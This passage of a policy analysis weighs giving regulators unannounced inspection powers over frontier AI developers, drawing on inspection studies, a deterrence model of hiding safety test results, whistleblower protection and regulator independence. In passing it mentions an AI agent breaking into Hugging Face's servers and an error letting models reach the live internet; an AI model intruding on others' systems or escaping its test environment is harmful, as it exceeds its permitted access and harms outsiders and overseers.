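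The convention's timetable would not suit AI, however. The host country can take up to 108 hours after inspectors reach its point of entry to let them into the site, partly so that both sides can negotiate what they will see. Inspectors can watch traffic leaving the site in the meantime, and chemicals often leave traces that are hard to remove, but deleted log entries may leave no trace. Inspectors at an AI developer would therefore have to secure the records before negotiating over access. The convention's history also offers little reassurance, because as of 2025 no country had ever requested a challenge inspection.

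### What the technical literature considers feasible

Researchers seem to disagree about whether inspections of AI developers are possible yet. Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels for audits, based on how confident an auditor can be in the result. They include unannounced inspections only in the highest level, which they considered infeasible in January 2026.

| Assurance level | Length and access | What it can catch | Rough cost | Ready, as estimated in January 2026 |
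|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months; the model and a few internal documents | Obvious gaps and failures | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| Moderate | Months; internal documents, samples of logs and staff interviews | Carelessness, and test results chosen because they look good | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| High | Years; all models and any process or decision | Most concealment, including large undeclared training runs | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
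| Very high | Continuous; secure logs, tests of chips for tampering, and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The estimates for the top two levels depend on developers and others making large investments soon.

By contrast, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, give periodic inspections of data centres their highest rating for readiness, meaning that they face no technological obstacle. Scher and Thiergart also thought that governments could begin physical inspections immediately. Ansari goes further and classes both surprise and periodic inspections as "currently deployable". Ansari cites Brundage and colleagues' contrary view but keeps the rating, despite a general policy of choosing the more cautious assessment when sources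 disagree.

Most of the disagreement disappears once we specify what the inspectors are supposed to find out. Barnett and colleagues have in mind officials who count chips and compare them with an inventory, which takes little expertise or equipment. They lower the rating to medium for inspections of a developer's safety and security practices, which are much closer to the Northmere case. A medium rating means that significant work remains before anyone can use such inspections in practice.

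Brundage and colleagues set a far more demanding standard. Its highest level should convince a sceptical foreign government that a developer is hiding nothing, and should hold up against a developer that has great resources and is actively trying to cheat. Unannounced visits are only one part of that level, and most of the missing technology is for other parts, namely secure chips and logs that nobody can secretly alter. They don't argue that an official would need such technology to enter an office and copy a test log.

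They expect a moderate-level audit to detect a breach like Northmere's, because the company chose a favourable result and left out a worse one. A surprise inspection could therefore be useful well before the highest level becomes possible. It could support only a modest claim, such as that Northmere left out one result, and not the claim that Northmere had no other dangerous models.

The main obstacle to a modest inspection is the need for expertise. Ansari notes that physical inspections take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The Northmere team needs engineers who can search an unfamiliar database, a biologist who can judge the test, forensic specialists and lawyers. METR sent three people to OpenAI who already knew a great deal about frontier models, and they still misunderstood some of the evidence until their third visit. For example, a recurring word on the message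 board was an agent's name, but it could easily be taken for a stage of the agents' project.

A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring developers to file a description of their record systems every year. Inspectors could then learn where each developer keeps its test logs, what its file names mean and how long each system stores data, without revealing that they plan to visit. The regulator could also keep a small permanent team and call in outside scientists when needed, as long as the scientists learn the developer's name only on the day of the inspection.

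Inspectors would also benefit from practice. Wasil and colleagues recommend exercises in which one group plans how to hide a violation and another works out how to detect it. A regulator could run one with a developer that volunteered. The developer would remove a test result from a report, and inspectors, told only that something was missing, would have three days to find it.

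## Whether the power would change developers' conduct, and at what cost

A regulator would rather deter developers from hiding test results than have inspectors find them later. No study shows whether inspections change how AI developers behave, but researchers have studied inspections of factories, hospitals and nursing homes. Most of these studies compare an inspection with no inspection, and only a few compare unannounced inspections with announced ones.

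### What a visit changes

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that the agency had not inspected. Injuries fell by 9.4 percent at the inspected firms relative to the others, though the true fall could be anywhere from about 2 to 18 percent. The cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. The researchers found no sign that the inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or closed more often.

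In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) said that the improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the study covered. The researchers counted insurance claims rather than injuries in employers' logs, because inspectors often make a firm record its injuries more completely. In the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large American factories more than doubled after the federal safety agency fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records. An AI regulator should expect a similar effect, so a developer that reports more incidents in the year after an inspection may only have started counting them properly.

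The US Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated its causal evidence as moderate. The agency had picked firms at random, but the researchers did not know which firms it had chosen from, so they had to find their own comparison group.

More inspections do not always help much. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, which doubled the rate of inspections at one group of industrial plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Those plants complied only slightly better. When officials chose which plants to inspect, they visited those they expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year and visited half of all plants less than once a year. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters. The researchers estimate that visits the regulator targeted cut pollution three times as much as the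 same number of random ones.

A regulator with six developers to watch can visit them all, so it gains less from choosing the right one. But once inside, its inspectors still have to choose which of thousands of test runs and messages to examine. Without a tip or another lead, they would be working much like the inspectors who made the random visits in Gujarat.

The inspectors who accredit American hospitals arrive without notice, and their visits offer evidence of how people behave while inspectors are present. Researchers at Harvard studied patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, in 1,984 hospitals. Of those admitted during an inspection, 7.03 percent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 percent of those admitted in the three weeks before or after. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the researchers found about one fewer death per 830 admissions.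 Miller, in *Under Scrutiny*, reports that the improvement did not seem to come from anything the inspectors check, such as infections. The researchers thought that doctors and nurses were more alert during inspections.

The death rate went back up after the inspectors left. If a factory fits a guard to a machine because of an inspection, the guard stays, but staff become less alert again. An AI regulator would therefore gain more from making a developer change its systems, such as having it move test logs to storage that staff cannot edit, than from a week of good behaviour.

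The prospect of an inspection may also change conduct. *Federal inspection timing, not compliance, associated with nursing home post-disaster outcomes* found that, after Hurricane Ian, residents of nursing homes with overdue safety inspections were more likely to need hospital treatment than residents of homes inspected on time. Among the homes inspected on time, whether a home had met the standards made no difference to this risk. Homes that expected inspectors may have kept their emergency plans in better order, or inspectors may have given useful advice. But the homes with overdue inspections may already have been worse.

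### What surprise adds

The cleanest test of surprise inspections is *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (2017), a study of 23 Danish public hospitals by Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues. The researchers gave each hospital an inspection date, but at 12 of them, chosen at random, the inspectors came about three months early. The inspectors found problems in 4.0 percent of their checks at those 12 hospitals and 3.5 percent at the other 11, a difference that chance could easily explain.

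However, the hospitals that knew the date had little reason to prepare, because the researchers had agreed that the results would stay private and would not affect accreditation. The trial also does not rule out a sizeable effect. Its margin of error includes a difference of 2.5 percentage points, which would mean about 70 percent more problems at the hospitals inspected without notice.

Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben (2013), in *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections*, studied Dutch nursing homes that inspectors visited first without notice and later by appointment. The unannounced visits did not reveal more risks or different ones, although they gave a better picture of the care. The order of the visits may have made the announced ones seem more effective than they were, because inspectors could already have known each home's weak points.

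Surprise seems to have mattered much more at Finnish food plants, where a bad grade leads to a follow-up inspection. Kosola, Kiviniemi and Lundén (2022), in *Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments*, found serious faults at about 16 percent of unannounced routine inspections and 7 percent of announced ones. The gap was widest for things that staff can fix quickly. Bad grades were nearly eight times as common at unannounced inspections for work clothes and nine times as common for storage hygiene, but only about three times as common for the upkeep of buildings and about twice as common for the plants' own sampling and tests. Warnings were not assigned at random, so some of the gap may reflect inspectors choosing to surprise plants they distrusted.

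A developer's test records are more like a food plant's own tests than its work clothes, which suggests that surprise would have a modest benefit. The benefit could be larger, though, because an engineer can delete a file even faster than a plant worker can change into clean clothes, and a developer has far more to lose from a bad result than the Danish hospitals did.

### When the fine is too small to matter

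The cost of a bad result to a developer in the EU depends largely on the fine. The 3 percent cap that Stan reported applies to large developers, and the €15 million cap applies only to those with a turnover below €500 million.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer has a turnover of €10 billion, which makes the largest possible fine €300 million. It is about to release a model that will add €3 million a day to its profits. The model does badly on a safety test, and reporting the result would delay the release while engineers built better safeguards. Hiding the result pays if

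days of delay × €3 million > chance of detection × €300 million.

With these figures, the chance of being caught must rise by one percentage point for each extra day of delay that the developer could avoid by hiding a result. A 20 percent chance is just enough to deter it from hiding a result that would cause a 20-day delay.

The regulator can catch a developer hiding results only if someone reports it and officials then find proof. Suppose that employees report four in ten hidden results. If an information request then produces proof one time in four, the chance of detection is 10 percent. An unannounced inspection that produces proof three times in four would raise that chance to 30 percent.

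| Delay avoided by hiding the result | Gain to the developer | Chance of detection needed to deter it | With information requests (10%) | With unannounced inspections (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | €15 million | 5% | Reports the result | Reports the result |
| 20 days | €60 million | 20% | Hides it | Reports the result |
| 60 days | €180 million | 60% | Hides it | Hides it |
| 120 days | €360 million | Even certain detection is not enough | Hides it | Hides it |

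The power to inspect changes the developer's decision only if the delay would be between 10 and 30 days. That effect is worth having, but the worst test results, which a regulator most needs to know about, would probably take the longest to fix. The range also shrinks if the developer expects less than the maximum fine. If it expected to pay €100 million, inspections would deter it only from hiding results that would delay it by up to 10 days.

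The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market. If a third of the extra profit came from the EU, a 200-day ban would cost the developer another €200 million. Inspections would then deter it from hiding results that would delay it by up to 50 days. Hiding a result that would delay it by 120 days would still be profitable unless the chance of detection was above 72 percent, far higher than any estimate of the chance of detecting a cartel. If the developer was listed, a fall in its share price, like those that followed cartel raids, would add to the penalty.

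Fines cannot deter mistakes that nobody has noticed, such as the setup error that let Anthropic's models onto the live internet. Inspections might prevent some of these mistakes, because an inspector who asks how staff isolate their tests gives them a reason to check. Levine lists inspectors' advice and greater awareness of safety among the possible reasons for the improvement in California.

### Few companies and few clear rules

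Cartel investigators know what they are looking for, because it is illegal for competitors to fix prices even if the prices are reasonable. Drug inspectors have detailed rules to work from. The rules for frontier AI in late 2026 mostly require developers to assess their models' risks, publish a safety plan and report honestly. Inspectors could prove that a developer had left out a test result or skipped a promised test, but it would be much harder to prove that its safeguards were too weak, because the rules rarely say how strong safeguards must be.

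Where a law holds developers to their own plans, developers can also protect themselves by promising less. If a plan says that staff will test each model "as appropriate", inspectors will struggle to show that the developer tested too little. A legislature that wants inspections to work should first specify in law which tests developers must run.

It is unclear which tests to require. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports that Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, said many evaluations do not measure how often a model creates software vulnerabilities or how much its responses vary. An inspector could therefore confirm that a developer had run every test in its plan and still know little about whether the model was safe.

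Regulators would also find it hard to learn whether inspections worked, because there are so few frontier developers. The Californian study used 818 firms. Suppose a regulator inspected three of six developers, chosen at random. The clearest possible result would be for all three to end up with better safety records than any of the others. Luck alone would produce that result one time in 20.

AI regulators would also have fewer people to tip them off than cartel or drug regulators do. Any member of a cartel can confess, and doctors and patients may notice that a drug does not work. Outsiders may notice when an AI agent breaks into their servers, as Hugging Face did, but they cannot see test results that the developer never published. Most tips about hidden results would have to come from the developer's own staff.

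### Employees who talk

In early October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (as cited in Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online.

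According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and the letter said he had carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

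OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what they shared, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, but the researchers fear that OpenAI's handling of the matter has discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. An engineer thinking of calling a regulator may well be more hesitant now, whoever was right.

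In the example above, a drop in tips from employees could cancel out the benefit of surprise. If employees reported one hidden result in ten instead of four in ten, the chance of detection with unannounced inspections would fall from 30 to 7.5 percent. That is lower than the 10 percent chance with information requests at the higher reporting rate.

The power to inspect could make it less risky for employees to speak up. Employees usually have to show a journalist or an outside evaluator a document to be believed, and companies dismiss people for copying documents. If officials can search the company's systems themselves, an employee only has to tell them which database to open and which date to check. An inspection law should say that no contract or company policy can stop employees from giving officials this information. It should also protect staff who answer questions from an evaluator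 the company has invited in.

Some tips will be wrong, and a few will come from people with a grudge, so officials should look for a second reason for suspicion, as they did in the Northmere example.

### What inspections would cost

At worst, an inspection could lead to the theft of a model's weights, but inspectors can avoid most of that risk by leaving the weights on the developer's computers. Inspections would have other drawbacks even if nothing went wrong.

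Staff who expect officials to read their messages may write less down. An engineer who is worried about a test might phone one colleague instead of posting the problem where 20 people could help solve it. That would harm safety work, which depends on people admitting what they do not understand. Staff may already be cautious because a court can order a company to hand over messages in a lawsuit, but inspections could make them more cautious.

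A regulator could limit the damage by relying mainly on logs and reading messages only when it suspects someone hid something. The law could also say that a frank warning the developer acted on is not evidence of a breach. Levine's experience with injury logs suggests that inspections would make a developer's required records more complete, even if its staff wrote fewer messages.

Developers would also lose research time. An inspection that occupied 30 people for a week at a company with 3,000 employees would take up about 0.02 percent of the company's work for the year. The loss could still be serious if those 30 were finishing a new model, since competitors would keep working. A regulator could promise not to visit in the weeks before a release, but staff would then know when they could safely hide something.

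An announced inspection might take more time than an unannounced one, because staff prepare for it. Danish doctors had complained that preparing for inspections kept them from patients, and Ehlers and colleagues found no sign that unannounced visits were more inconvenient than announced ones. Klerks and colleagues found evidence that unannounced visits reduced the burden on nursing homes.

Inspections would also increase the competition for experts. If a government hires someone who can read a frontier developer's test logs, an outside evaluator or a developer's safety team has to do without them. The field is so small that conflicts of interest are hard to avoid. Curi reports that an Anthropic employee recently left to join METR. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to an AI safety expert who has joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, although a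 spokesperson said the expert joined the board after the investigation ended. METR says it takes no money from frontier developers, but some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the companies.

A regulator could reduce the number of AI experts it needs by having ordinary forensic specialists lock accounts and copy files. It probably couldn't find enough experts with no ties to any developer, so it should publish its experts' ties and not let anyone help inspect a company in which they have a personal interest.

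### Inspectors who answer to politicians

Politicians might use inspections to punish companies they dislike or protect ones they favour. The US government's AI testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), shows how such influence could arise. CAISSI is part of the Commerce Department. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the news site The Information reported in October 2026 a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to the director of its science office and the national cyber director.

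In November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former government officials, reported that the government had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics worry that the White House could change or play down the centre's findings to please the industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

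CAISSI would benefit from more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. At $400,000 per person, that would pay for 25 people and leave nothing for computers. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why.

CAISI tests models but has no power to inspect companies without notice. If it had that power, a president could press it to inspect a developer whose leaders had criticised the government, or to leave alone one whose leaders were allies. Requiring a judge's approval would make it harder to harass critics, especially if the agency had to choose companies at random or show evidence of a breach. But this requirement would not prevent favouritism towards allies, because judges would review only the inspections that the agency requested.

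The law could require a minimum number of inspections of each developer every year, as American law does for mines, and make the agency publish how many it carried out. The head of the agency should also have a fixed term and some protection from dismissal. One director of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation lasted only a few days in April, and the next resigned after a few months.
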